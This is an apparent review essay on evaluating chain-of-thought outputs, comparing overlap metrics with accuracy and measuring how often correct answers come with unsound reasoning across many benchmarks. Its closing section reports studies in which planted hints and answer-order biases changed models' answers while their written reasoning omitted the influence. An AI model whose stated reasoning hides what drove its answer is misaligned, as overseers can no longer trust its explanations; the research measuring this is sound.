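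They also fine-tuned UnifiedQA, a smaller model built for question answering, to produce the same kind of output. Annotators rated whether each justification was relevant, correct and complete, and the last column shows how many met all three criteria.

| Set-up | Accuracy | ROUGE-L | Sentence similarity | Fully good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, no exemplars | 74.04% | – | – | – |
| GPT-3, two exemplars with answers only | 73.97% | – | – | – |
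| GPT-3, two exemplars with explanations | 74.61% | 0.351 | 0.561 | 52.5% |
| GPT-3, two exemplars with lectures and explanations | 75.17% | 0.323 | 0.595 | 65.2% |
| UnifiedQA, fine-tuned on lectures and explanations | 74.11% | 0.714 | 0.811 | 56.9% |

The four GPT-3 accuracies are very close. The model answered about three fewer of the 4,241 questions correctly with answer-only exemplars than with none. Adding lectures and explanations to the exemplars raised the number of correct answers by about 51, or 1.20 percentage points. Lu and colleagues present this gain as a benefit of chain-of-thought prompting.

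That gain of 1.20 points may be chance. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.66 points, from $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25 / 4241}$. If the two prompts had been tested on separate samples of questions, the difference would have a standard error of about 0.94 points, and a gain of this size would be unremarkable. Because both were tested on the same questions, the standard error of the difference depends on how many answers changed between right and wrong. The gain is significant at the usual 5% level only if fewer than about 16% of answers changed in this way. Two exemplars was also the best number for this prompt among those the researchers tried, and accuracy fell when they added more.

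Adding lectures changed the text much more than the answers. The share of fully good justifications rose by almost 13 points, while ROUGE-L fell from 0.351 to 0.323. Sentence similarity rose, so the overlap metrics moved in opposite directions. Part of the fall in ROUGE-L may come from a change in the reference text, if the longer outputs were compared with lectures as well as explanations. Still, choosing by ROUGE-L would have meant picking the prompt without lectures, which people liked less and which was, if anything, slightly less accurate.

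UnifiedQA's ROUGE-L score was more than twice GPT-3's, though their accuracy was about the same. The benchmark's construction probably explains the gap in ROUGE-L. The 17,798 questions that have a lecture share only 261 lectures, an average of 68 questions each. A model trained on 12,726 of the questions is trained on the same lectures repeatedly and can learn to reproduce them. UnifiedQA's BLEU-4 score of 0.370, compared with 0.052 for GPT-3, fits this explanation well.

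Reproducing the right lecture barely helps a model choose the right answer. When Lu and colleagues put the human-written lecture in GPT-3's prompt, the model answered 73.59% of questions correctly, no better than without it. With the human-written explanation in the prompt, it answered 94.03% correctly, but the explanation often gives the answer away, so that score doesn't measure reasoning. Where a question has both texts, the lecture makes up roughly 70% of the words, so most of the available overlap comes from text that has little to do with which option is correct.

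### When the explanation comes first

Lu and colleagues also tried putting the text before the answer, on 1,000 of the questions. Accuracy dropped sharply.

| Order of the output | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer, lecture, explanation | 73.6% |
| Lecture, answer | 60.6% |
| Explanation, answer | 56.0% |
| Lecture, explanation, answer | 55.4% |
| Explanation, lecture, answer | 51.5% |

The main reason they give is that a model that writes a long text first is more likely to stop early, or use up its token limit, before it reaches the answer. Such an output gets no credit for the answer, but it can contain an excellent explanation and would keep its overlap score.

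Truncation probably doesn't explain the whole drop, though. Lectures are more than twice as long as explanations, so a token limit should reduce accuracy more when the lecture comes first, but accuracy fell less in that order. The size of the drop is also hard to explain by truncation alone. If outputs without an answer scored at the chance rate of about 40% and all the others kept the original 73.6%, about 65% of the outputs in the worst order would have had to lack an answer. Some of the explanations were probably wrong and led to wrong answers, and Lu and colleagues found wrong, irrelevant and incomplete reasoning among the model's failures. A count of outputs with no answer would show how much each cause contributed.

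The ScienceQA questions don't seem to be the problem, since they were one of the exceptions where Sprague and colleagues found a published gain from step-by-step prompting.

### Engineering rules and short explanations

*DesignQA* (Doris, Grandi and colleagues, 2024) tested models on the 140-page rulebook of a competition in which students design and build a racing car. For some questions, the model had to decide whether a design complied with a rule and explain why. Of these, 120 were about dimensions in engineering drawings and 16 were about performance, such as whether a part could bear a load. Each question had only one reference explanation, written by a human.

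Some models got the full rulebook. The others got excerpts that a search program had picked out for each question.

| System | Performance: accuracy | Performance: ROUGE-L | Dimensions: accuracy | Dimensions: ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, full rulebook | 93.8% | 0.408 | 82.5% | 0.344 |
| Claude 3 Opus, excerpts | 87.5% | 0.354 | 50.8% | 0.295 |
| GPT-4o, excerpts | 75.0% | 0.367 | 67.5% | 0.255 |
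| GPT-4, full rulebook | 56.3% | 0.342 | 53.3% | 0.296 |
| GPT-4, excerpts | 56.3% | 0.306 | 30.0% | 0.235 |
| LLaVA-1.5, excerpts | 53.6% | 0.321 | 40.8% | 0.241 |
| Gemini 1.0, excerpts | 43.8% | 0.444 | 52.5% | 0.344 |

On the performance questions, Gemini 1.0 had the highest ROUGE-L and the lowest accuracy. It got 7 of the 16 right, while GPT-4o with the full rulebook got 15. Even with so few questions, that accuracy gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 0.036 difference in ROUGE-L could easily be due to chance. On the dimension questions, Gemini tied for the highest ROUGE-L, but its accuracy was 52.5%. Two-thirds of the designs in that set comply with the rule, so always answering "yes" would have scored about 67%.

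Doris and colleagues suspect that Gemini scored well on overlap because it wrote short explanations, closer in length to the human references. Most of the other models wrote much more than the references did. Answering before explaining can't be the cause on the dimension questions, because the prompt told the models to explain first.

But Gemini is the exception in this table. The other six systems rank in nearly the same order by ROUGE-L as by accuracy on the performance questions. Sentence similarity was less misleading than ROUGE-L. It ranked GPT-4o with the full rulebook first on both question sets, tied with Claude on the performance questions.

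Naghavi Khanghah, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MCERF*, returned to the same benchmark with newer models and a retriever that searches images of the rulebook's pages instead of extracted text. They write that overlap scores show "opposite trends" to accuracy. Their own results support this only in part:

| System | Dimensions: accuracy | Dimensions: ROUGE-L | Performance: accuracy | Performance: ROUGE-L |
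|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, old retriever | 68% | 0.26 | 75% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o, new retriever | 75% | 0.27 | 75% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 mini, new retriever | 77% | 0.32 | 75% | 0.26 |
| The same, five runs combined | 75% | 0.31 | 75% | 0.22 |
| The same, more reasoning | 80% | 0.32 | 81% | 0.26 |
| The same, more reasoning and images described in text | 82% | 0.27 | 94% | 0.28 |

With GPT-4o, the new retriever raised accuracy, BLEU, ROUGE-L and sentence similarity on dimensions questions. On performance questions, it lowered ROUGE-L but did not change accuracy. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 mini also raised accuracy and ROUGE-L on dimensions questions, and lowered ROUGE-L on performance questions without changing accuracy.

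Among the four GPT-5 mini versions, accuracy and ROUGE-L clearly diverged only on the dimension questions, where the version that first turns images into text descriptions had the highest accuracy and the lowest ROUGE-L. On the performance questions, the same version scored highest on both measures. The evidence for divergence is weak because the researchers ran each version once, and a difference of two points on 120 questions is two or three answers.

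Comparing the newer systems with the best older one supports the claim better. GPT-5 mini with image descriptions matched the 94% accuracy of GPT-4o with the full rulebook on performance questions, but its ROUGE-L was 0.28, compared with 0.41 for GPT-4o. Naghavi Khanghah and colleagues say their system's explanations were accurate and detailed but were structured and worded differently from the references. This is plausible, although a correct yes-or-no answer doesn't prove that its explanation was right.

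(Their table also credits Gemini 1.0 with 88% on the performance questions, which would remove the most striking result in *DesignQA*. Three of the figures in that column match the original figures for the model one row further down, so this is almost certainly a copying error.)

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a prompt. Gemini and GPT-4o differ in training, how much of the rulebook they received, and how much they tend to write. The later comparisons change the retriever, the model, or the image processing, sometimes all at once. They show that overlap and accuracy can rank systems differently, which makes it more plausible that a prompt could also affect the two measures differently.

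### Two metrics, two rankings

Comparisons between models can also depend on which overlap metric researchers use. In *Semantic Self-Consistency*, Knappe, Li and colleagues (2024) sampled ten step-by-step solutions to each question and took a vote on the answer. On AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra word problems, GPT-3.5 got 59.4% right by simple majority vote, compared with 24.8% for Llama 2 and 25.6% for Mistral. But GPT-3.5's average ROUGE score over three datasets was lower than that of either other model.

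The researchers attribute this to GPT-3.5 writing in more detail than the reference solutions. Their length figures fit this explanation for two of the three datasets, including AQuA-RAT, where GPT-3.5's solutions were about twice as long as those of the other two models. On the third dataset, which has simpler arithmetic problems, all three models wrote about the same amount.

Knappe and colleagues report no correlation between BLEU and accuracy, but the numbers they list next to BLEU are the accuracy gains from their new voting methods. BLEU closely matches the accuracy of simple majority voting. On each of the three datasets, both measures rank the five tested models in the same order, except for one swapped pair of neighbours. BLEU also ranks GPT-3.5 above Llama 2 and Mistral every time, while the average ROUGE score ranks it below both.

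### Changing only the prompt

The best evidence about prompts comes from tests that use the same model and questions throughout. These tests provide good evidence that exemplars alone can raise overlap. The evidence that a prompt can raise overlap while lowering accuracy is much weaker and comes mainly from one model.

In *Beyond Task Performance*, Shukor, Rame and colleagues (2023) used VQA-X, one of Kayser and colleagues' three sets of questions about images, to test open models that take both images and text. They measured overlap with CIDEr, which compares runs of words with several references and gives more weight to runs that are rare in the dataset. CIDEr scores can go above 100.

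In one experiment, the prompt gave IDEFICS-9B an image, a question and the correct answer, and asked only for an explanation. The exemplars had human-written explanations. The model's CIDEr score was 67.4 with two examples whose images had been removed, 80.1 with four full exemplars and 90.2 with 32. Better answers can't account for any of this rise, because the prompt always included the correct answer. CIDEr alone doesn't show whether the explanations became more convincing or just more like the annotators' writing.

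When the same model answered questions without explaining, increasing the number of exemplars from four to 32 raised its accuracy only from 74.6% to 76.0%. The accuracy of OpenFlamingo v1, another 9-billion-parameter model, rose more, from 64.1% to 71.2%, while its CIDEr on the explanation task rose from 67.4 to 84.1. So the same increase in exemplars can raise overlap a lot while raising accuracy either slightly or substantially.

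Shukor and colleagues then asked for both outputs at once, an answer followed by "because" and an explanation. With 16 exemplars, the results compare with those of the separate prompts as follows:

| Model | Accuracy: answer only | Accuracy: both | CIDEr: explanation only | CIDEr: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo v1 9B | 69.7% | 72.1% | 80.5 | 77.9 |
| OpenFlamingo v2 9B | 73.1% | 74.9% | 80.4 | 77.2 |
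| IDEFICS-9B | 76.1% | 76.8% | 88.6 | 83.6 |
| IDEFICS-9B, instruction-tuned | 84.4% | 81.2% | 96.3 | 103.4 |

Asking for both an answer and an explanation raised accuracy and lowered CIDEr for three of the four models, and did the opposite for the fourth. Some drop in CIDEr is unsurprising, because the models now had to explain their own answers, which were sometimes wrong, instead of the correct ones.

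The instruction-tuned model (one with further training to follow instructions) did the reverse. Its accuracy fell by 3 points, but its CIDEr rose by 7 even though it no longer had the correct answer. CIDEr also rose and accuracy fell with 4, 8 and 32 exemplars, although with 32 accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. Since the model answered before it explained, its explanations can't have lowered its accuracy. The longer exemplars might have distracted it, or it might have answered in a form that the marking program didn't accept.

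Shukor and colleagues ran each experiment three times with different exemplars, which gives some protection against chance. Where they report the standard deviation of the explanation scores, it is at most about 3 points. But all four models date from 2023 and are small by current standards, and the questions come from a single dataset. Shukor and colleagues also don't report CIDEr separately for right and wrong answers, so there isn't enough data to fill in the formula at the start of this section.

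The same researchers found that overlap can rise while factuality falls. They had the models caption photographs and counted how many captions mentioned an object that wasn't there. With OpenFlamingo v2, going from 4 exemplars to 32 raised the CIDEr overlap score from 87.4 to 99.6, but also raised the share of captions with an invented object from 5.0% to 9.0%. The first four exemplars had improved both measures. With IDEFICS-9B, the share of captions with an invented object hardly changed between 4 and 32 exemplars, so the rise isn't a general effect of adding exemplars.

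The comparison of GPT-3 prompts with and without lectures also changed only the prompt. There, ROUGE-L fell while accuracy rose very slightly.

In *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations that more closely resemble human ones are also more useful. They prompted four language models to write explanations without revealing or hinting at the answer, giving them either no exemplars or four human-written ones. They then gave the explanations to separate classifiers, four small models that they fine-tuned and three larger ones that they didn't, and measured the classifiers' accuracy.

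On e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the exemplars raised ROUGE-1, the single-word version of ROUGE, for all four writers. GPT-4o mini's score rose from 0.333 to 0.366. But the explanations it wrote with exemplars raised the fine-tuned classifiers' accuracy by 17.1 points over giving them no explanation, slightly less than the 19.4 points from those it wrote without exemplars. Across the four writers and two groups of classifiers, explanations written with exemplars led to higher accuracy in only three of eight comparisons. On a set of health claims, exemplars barely changed ROUGE-1 and again had no consistent effect on accuracy.

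Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between classifiers, so they don't show that exemplars made the explanations worse. They also measure whether a text helps another model, not whether the model that wrote it answers correctly.

In Dhaini and colleagues' data, overlap scores identified the model that wrote the most useful explanations, but they didn't reliably identify the better prompt for a given model. GPT-4o mini had the highest ROUGE-1 on e-SNLI and Llama 3 had the highest on the health claims, and in each case that model's explanations also led to the best classifier accuracy. Dhaini and colleagues report a strong correlation between overlap and usefulness.

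## How often do sound reasoning and correct answers come apart?

Overlap scores don't measure whether reasoning text is sound (factual and consistent with the final answer), so researchers have to check the text by hand, with rules or with another model. In tests of 2022 models on questions about short texts, between 2% and 22% of correct answers had explanations with factual errors. On competition maths in 2025, often half or more of the correct answers had faulty reasoning. That share has since become much smaller for the best models.

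### Four kinds of output

| | Sound reasoning | Unsound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | The user can check the answer and reuse the method on a similar problem | The answer works this time, but the user may learn a wrong method or repeat a false reason |
| **Wrong answer** | Usually a sign of an ambiguous question, a wrong answer key or a marking error | A user who checks the text can catch the mistake |

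Sound reasoning should rarely lead to a wrong answer, because an answer reached through true statements is normally right. Marking errors like those Cheng and colleagues found can create exceptions.

Suppose two prompts each get 70 of 100 questions right:

| | Right, sound | Right, unsound | Wrong, sound | Wrong, unsound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 66 | 4 | 1 | 29 |
| Prompt B | 40 | 30 | 1 | 29 |

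Prompts A and B both reach 70% accuracy, but the reasoning is unsound for 6% of prompt A's right answers and 43% of prompt B's. With prompt A, unsound reasoning strongly suggests a wrong answer, since only 4 of the 33 unsound texts come with a right one. With prompt B, 30 of the 59 unsound texts come with a right answer, so finding a mistake in the text is little help in predicting whether the answer is wrong.

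Many papers report only accuracy and the share of sound texts. Writing $RS$, $RU$, $WS$ and $WU$ for the four cells as shares of all questions, the difference between those two figures is

$$(RS + RU) - (RS + WS) = RU - WS$$

This equals the share of questions with a right answer and unsound reasoning only if $WS$ is zero.

### Explanations that misstate the facts

Ye and Durrett ran the founding study, using 250 test questions from each of three datasets. In the first, a synthetic dataset, the model read short statements such as "Danielle is a student" and "Mary hangs out with Danielle", mixed with distractors, and had to say who hangs out with a student. The second, Adversarial HotpotQA, asks questions about four paragraphs, two of which are meant to mislead. The third, e-SNLI, asks whether one sentence follows from another.

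They tested OPT, an open model with 175 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models: the original GPT-3, InstructGPT (text-davinci-001) and text-davinci-002. Each cell below shows accuracy with three kinds of exemplars, in this order: answer only, reasoning then answer, and answer then reasoning.

| Model | Synthetic | HotpotQA | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 40.5 / 29.6 / 40.2 | 49.7 / 52.6 / 43.3 | 44.0 / 39.3 / 43.4 |
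| GPT-3 | 49.5 / 47.1 / 51.3 | 49.1 / 54.1 / 48.7 | 43.3 / 40.4 / 48.7 |
| InstructGPT | 54.8 / 58.5 / 53.6 | 53.2 / 58.2 / 51.5 | 56.8 / 41.8 / 59.4 |
| text-davinci-002 | 72.0 / 86.9 / 81.1 | 77.7 / 82.4 / 77.2 | 69.1 / 75.6 / 69.4 |

(The paper's prose gives InstructGPT's gain on HotpotQA as 56.8 to 59.4, but those are its e-SNLI figures.)

Only text-davinci-002 was more accurate on all three datasets when it reasoned before answering. InstructGPT's accuracy fell by 15 points on e-SNLI. These results are averages over three to five sets of exemplars, and accuracy often varied by several points between sets, so the smaller differences mean little.

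Ye and Durrett then checked the explanations, using rules for the synthetic task and reading them by hand for HotpotQA. When InstructGPT answered the synthetic questions before explaining, 95.2% of its explanations were consistent with its answers, but only 51.6% were factual. About half of the explanations therefore supported the answer by misstating the passage. The model's accuracy was 54.8%, which differs from the 53.6% in the table because the check used a single set of exemplars.

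They also give the share of questions, $M$, on which the answer was right and the explanation factual, or the answer wrong and the explanation not. With accuracy $A$ and factuality $F$, that is enough to recover all four cells, starting from

$$\text{right and factual} = \tfrac{1}{2}(A + F + M - 1)$$

For InstructGPT's answer-first run, $M$ was 89.6%, which gives 48.0%.

| Set-up | Right, factual | Right, not factual | Wrong, factual | Wrong, not factual |
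|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, synthetic, answer first | 48.0% | 6.8% | 3.6% | 41.6% |
| InstructGPT, synthetic, reasoning first | 48.8% | 9.6% | 24.0% | 17.6% |
| InstructGPT, HotpotQA, answer first | 50.4% | 3.6% | 18.8% | 27.2% |
| InstructGPT, HotpotQA, reasoning first | 60.8% | 1.2% | 18.8% | 19.2% |
| GPT-3, synthetic, reasoning first | 36.4% | 10.4% | 22.8% | 30.4% |
| text-davinci-002, synthetic, reasoning first | 84.4% | 1.6% | 7.2% | 6.8% |

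In the first row, 12% of the right answers (6.8 of the 54.8 points of accuracy) came with a false explanation. Across all ten set-ups checked for factuality, this share ranges from 2% (text-davinci-002, and InstructGPT on HotpotQA with reasoning first) to 22% (GPT-3).

These shares leave out explanations that were true but didn't support the answer, so the total share with unsound reasoning may be higher. The "wrong, factual" column shows how common such explanations could be. When InstructGPT wrote its reasoning before its answer, it often quoted true statements from the synthetic passage and still gave the wrong name.

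### A false explanation as a warning

In InstructGPT's answer-first run on the synthetic task, 93% of answers with a factual explanation were right, compared with 14% of the others. Part of this gap is logically necessary, because true statements can't support a wrong answer. If every explanation supports its answer, the explanations for wrong answers must contain something false. Of the answers with a consistent explanation, 56% were right, barely above the overall accuracy, so consistency alone was almost useless for identifying correct answers.

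The signal is still useful because checking a quoted fact can be much easier than answering the question. For each synthetic question, Ye and Durrett went through InstructGPT's five most probable answers in order and chose the first one with a factual explanation. Accuracy rose from 52.4% to 74.8%. The check was easy here because a factual explanation had to repeat two statements from the passage exactly.

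On HotpotQA, they approximated factuality by the share of an explanation's words that also appear in the passage. For an explanation with sentences $E$ and a passage with paragraphs $P$, the score is

$$v = \min_{E}\, \max_{P}\, \frac{|E \cap P|}{|E|}$$

Each sentence gets the score of its best-matching paragraph, and the worst sentence sets the score for the whole explanation. They used a simpler version on e-SNLI. A small model trained on a few labelled examples then adjusted InstructGPT's answer probabilities $p$ using this score:

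$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}(W[p; v] + b)$$

With 128 labelled examples, an adjustment that used the explanations raised accuracy on e-SNLI from 59.4% to 68.5%. An adjustment that ignored them reached 65.4%, so the explanations account for about 3 points of the 9-point gain.

On HotpotQA, the score was used to decide which answers to trust. If a system may decline the questions it is least sure of, a good confidence score raises its accuracy on the rest. With 64 labelled examples, accuracy averaged over every possible cut-off rose from 64.4% to 68.8%. The score is a weak check by the paper's own account. It would miss the manga error described earlier, because the number 64 does appear in the passage.

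### Checking each step

Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, built PrOntoQA, a test in which a program can check every step of a model's reasoning. A typical question includes the facts that each cat is a carnivore and that no carnivore is herbivorous, along with some irrelevant facts, and the model must judge whether it is true that Fae, a cat, is not herbivorous. Most versions use invented words such as "wumpus" in place of "cat", so the model can't rely on facts about animals from its training data.

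The program translates each sentence of the output into logic and sorts the steps by three properties:

- Validity: does the step follow from what came before?
- Atomicity: does it apply one rule, or skip over an intermediate conclusion?
- Utility: does it lead towards the answer, or is it true but beside the point?

On the hardest questions with invented words, which need five deductions, text-davinci-002 was good at single deductions but bad at choosing between them. Of its steps, 93.2% were valid under the rule the exemplars used. Its first departure from the correct proof was most often a valid step that didn't help reach the answer, such as deducing that Fae is a mammal.

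Saparov and He conclude that answer accuracy is a good measure of reasoning. Across 48 experiments with 400 questions each, accuracy correlated poorly with the share of proofs in which every necessary step was valid and atomic, but well with a looser measure that also accepted proofs with skipped or combined steps.

A correlation across experiments, however, doesn't show how many right answers had a valid proof. Suppose a model proves a share $q$ of true-or-false questions and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is $q + (1-q)/2$, which is perfectly correlated with $q$. But if $q$ is 40%, accuracy is 70%, and 30 of those 70 points come from lucky guesses. The looser measure also accepts a proof with invalid steps if the text contains a valid path from the premises to the conclusion.

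*Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2024) checked models' reasoning on questions about real-world facts. A knowledge graph stores facts as links. For example, one link connects Justin Bieber to his father, Jeremy, and a second connects Jeremy to Justin's brother, Jaxon. A program matched each step of a model's reasoning to a link in the graph Freebase, then tested whether the links formed a path from the question to the right answer.

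With ordinary few-shot step-by-step prompts, ChatGPT scored 49.85 for its answers and 37.13 for its reasoning on the CWQ dataset. On GrailQA, which is more complex, it scored 23.69 and 4.17. A reasoning path counts as valid only if it reaches the right answer, so $WS$ is zero and the gap between the two scores approximates $RU$. About a quarter of ChatGPT's right answers on CWQ therefore had no valid path, as did about four-fifths on GrailQA. Across six models, the average gap was 15.76 points on CWQ and 16.44 on GrailQA.

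Both figures are probably too high. Two people checked 100 of ChatGPT's CWQ outputs and found that the program recognised only 84% of the valid paths, though 95% of the paths it accepted were valid. Correcting for this would raise the reasoning score to about 42 and lower the share of correct answers without a valid path to roughly 15%. There was no such check for GrailQA. The program would also reject valid reasoning that relied on facts missing from Freebase.

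Nguyen and colleagues report that the gap between answer and reasoning scores grows with model size. It does on GrailQA, but on CWQ ChatGPT had a smaller gap than two much smaller Qwen models. On both datasets, a smaller share of right answers had faulty reasoning for ChatGPT than for any of the other five models. Adding a plan to each exemplar raised ChatGPT's answer and reasoning scores on CWQ by 1 to 2 points each, so the gap hardly changed.

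In *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) had people label 1,002 reasoning chains from three models to create the REVEAL dataset. Annotators compared each factual step with up to three Wikipedia paragraphs and judged each logical step against the steps before it. Only 200 chains (20%) passed on every step. A logical error appeared in 18.5% of the chains, and 77.3% had a factual step that the paragraphs didn't fully support.

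However, unsupported steps aren't necessarily false. In a sample of 40, 21 were true. Often the paragraph was relevant but omitted background knowledge, such as which football clubs play in Spain's La Liga. These figures also combine chains with right and wrong answers, so they don't show how often right answers come with faulty reasoning. Even people found the labels difficult, and Jacovi and colleagues set aside another 224 chains on which annotators disagreed too much.

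In *GRACE* (2026), a more recent benchmark of reasoning about a supplied text, 49.5% of the outputs with at least one unsupported or illogical step still reached the right answer. In some of these cases, the model ignored the supplied text and used a remembered fact that happened to agree with the answer key. In others, it made a mistake and later corrected it. The share of outputs with right answers that contain a faulty step could be quite different from 49.5%.

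### Right numbers without a proof

Competition maths is a good place to look for unsound reasoning behind right answers, because finding a number can be much easier than proving it is correct. Suppose the task is to find the largest $C$ for which $a + b \ge C\sqrt{ab}$ holds for all positive $a$ and $b$. Trying $a = b = 1$ gives the correct answer, 2, but doesn't prove that the inequality holds with $C = 2$ for all other values.

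In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025; not the team that built DeepSeek-R1) had mathematics graduate students grade solutions by two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. On 146 problems with a definite answer, the models got 117 right (80.1%), but only 58 solutions were sound, all of them with the right answer. The other 59 right answers, about half of the 117, came with faulty reasoning. The remaining 29 solutions had faulty reasoning and wrong answers.

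The models gave 13 right answers to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but none of the answers came with a sound solution. A solution failed if even one step didn't follow. Common faults were guessing from a pattern and errors of logic. The models may also have remembered some of the answers, since past Olympiad problems are widely available.

Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) avoided that source of right answers in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* by commissioning 200 new problems from former Olympiad medallists. In their benchmark, IneqMath, one language model checked the answer and four others each checked for one type of fault: generalising from a few examples, skipping a necessary argument, rounding where the proof needs exact values, and miscalculating. They tested 29 models without exemplars.

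| Model | Right answer | Right answer and sound steps | Right answers with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 92% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 87% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% | 76% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 43% |

Grok 3 mini got the most answers right of any model in the study but was far from the best at producing sound solutions, while o3 was the best at producing them despite getting little more than a third of the answers right.

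A limit of 10,000 tokens lowered some models' scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 7% of the answers right under this limit, but produced fully sound solutions to 43% of a 40-problem subset in a later experiment. o1's result stayed at 8.0% when the researchers raised the limit to 40,000 tokens, so the limit doesn't explain it. The judging models agreed well with human labels, but a sound solution had to pass all four judges that looked for faults, and any of them could reject it by mistake.

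Exemplars lowered o1's answer accuracy without improving its reasoning. The IneqMath project's website reports that accuracy fell from 62.5% with no exemplars to 55.5% with one and 53.0% with three, while the share of fully sound solutions peaked at 8.0%. Most of the lost correct answers probably had no sound solution behind them, so accuracy alone would give the misleading impression that the exemplars had damaged o1's reasoning.

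### Has the gap narrowed?

The gap between correct answers and sound reasoning has narrowed a great deal for the strongest models on competition problems. The cleanest comparison comes from IneqMath's public leaderboard, which uses the same problems and judges for each model. GPT-5, released in August 2025, answers 66.5% of the problems correctly and gives fully sound solutions to 47.0%. It gets only slightly more right answers than o1, but the share of right answers with a flawed solution fell from 87% for o1 to 29% for GPT-5.

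Tests that grade whole proofs show an even faster change. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), human experts graded several reasoning models' solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro got a non-trivial score, 25%. Enterprise DNA (2026) reported results on the 2026 Olympiad from MathArena, an evaluation group at ETH Zurich. GPT-5.4 scored 95.24%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 47%.

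The problems and the graders both changed between those two tests. In 2026, three language models did the grading. *RefGrader* (2025) found that a language model tended to give too many points to weak and partly correct proofs but graded good ones more accurately. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a grader without a reference solution overscored the worst proofs by an average of 1.7 points out of 7. In 16 of its 20 largest disagreements with human graders, the proof was polished but fundamentally wrong. This bias could inflate the middling scores of 2026, but it can hardly explain a rise in the best score from 25% to 95%.

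Smaller models have improved too. Cline, which makes coding tools, reports in *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 out of 42 in a blind-graded run on the 2026 IMO problems, where the gold medal cutoff was 29.

Results vary more on harder problems. Wizwand's *Mathematical Proof on IMO-ProofBench*, a leaderboard from March 2026, lists DeepSeek-Math-V2 at 99 on the basic problems and 61.9 on the advanced ones, where Aletheia scored 91.9 and GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 35.7. In June 2026, paid experts graded AI proofs of unpublished research-level problems. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports mixed results, even though the graders accepted proofs with minor flaws that looked easy to repair.

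Formal proofs depend less on a grader's judgement. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, had models write proofs in a simple logical language that a program can check. On one proof-writing task, GPT-4.1 scored 35%, DeepSeek 3.1 49% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94%. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems where only the answers are marked, all three scored between 87.6% and 91.5%. The tasks differ, so this comparison doesn't directly measure unsound reasoning behind right answers, but it shows that models with similar answer scores can differ greatly in their ability to write a proof.

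### Is the text just a bad record?

When a model gives a correct answer with flawed written reasoning, it may have worked out the answer properly and then described the work badly. This is possible because current models do some computation that never appears in the text, and a reasoning model often writes its final solution only after a long trace that graders may not see.

Grading rules partly measure the write-up. The judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of graded AI proofs, could pass a proof with a small computational slip but had to fail one that left out heavy algebra, even if it outlined the method. The prompt had told the models not to skip steps, so the judges were to assume that a model that skipped one couldn't do it. That rule is reasonable for an exam, but it can fail a model that did the algebra elsewhere. An automatic grader in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation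 of Natural Language Math Proofs* gave near-zero scores even to solutions that began with a failed attempt and then restarted with a correct proof, whereas human graders judged only the final argument.

The reply that a flawed solution may be a careless summary of sound reasoning is more plausible for some faults than for others. The model may have worked out a missing argument without writing it down, but a conclusion drawn from two or three examples is hard to read as a summary of a proof, even a careless one. On IneqMath, the judges found conclusions of this kind in about 65% of o1's solutions and only 6.5% of o3's. Most of o3's failures were missing arguments, so the reply is much more plausible for o3 than for o1.

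It also predicts that answers should usually be right even when the text is faulty. In the 2022 tests they usually weren't. With reasoning first, only 4 of text-davinci-002's 21 false explanations on the synthetic task came with a right answer, and only 3 of InstructGPT's 51 on HotpotQA. The reply has more room in Guo and colleagues' maths data, where 59 of the 88 faulty solutions had the right answer. But guessing or memory could also have produced those answers, and the grades can't distinguish these from sound work that the model left out. (Whether the written steps caused the answer at all is a separate question, which requires experiments that change the text.)

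Arkoudas and Batzoglou offer evidence for a weaker version of the reply. Models often wrote proofs containing an invalid inference that they rejected when they saw it on its own. Careless notation can't explain this, because the checking program tolerated minor slips of form and looked for the first real error.

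## Does the answer depend on the reasoning the model writes?

Whether the answer depends on the written reasoning varies with the task and the model. Changing the steps usually changes the answer if the model can't solve the problem without them, but often makes no difference if it could have answered at once. Even when the answer does depend on the reasoning, the text can leave out whatever influenced the model most.

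Reading a model's reasoning isn't enough to tell whether its answer depends on that reasoning. Suppose every exemplar in a prompt has the answer (A), and (A) is also right for the new question. A model that argues soundly for (A) might still have picked it because of the pattern. To find out, a researcher has to change something, for example by moving the right answer to (C), and see which answer the model gives.

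### Planting a hint

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) reordered the options in a few-shot prompt so that every exemplar's answer was (A). In another version, they suggested a wrong answer in the prompt. According to *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026), both biases influenced the models' answers without any corresponding change in the stated reasoning.

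Later versions of the test usually ask each question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that points to a different option. The researchers keep only the questions where the answer switched to the hinted option, and count how often the reasoning mentions the hint. If 20 answers switch and the reasoning mentions the hint in 5 of them, the acknowledgement rate is 25%.

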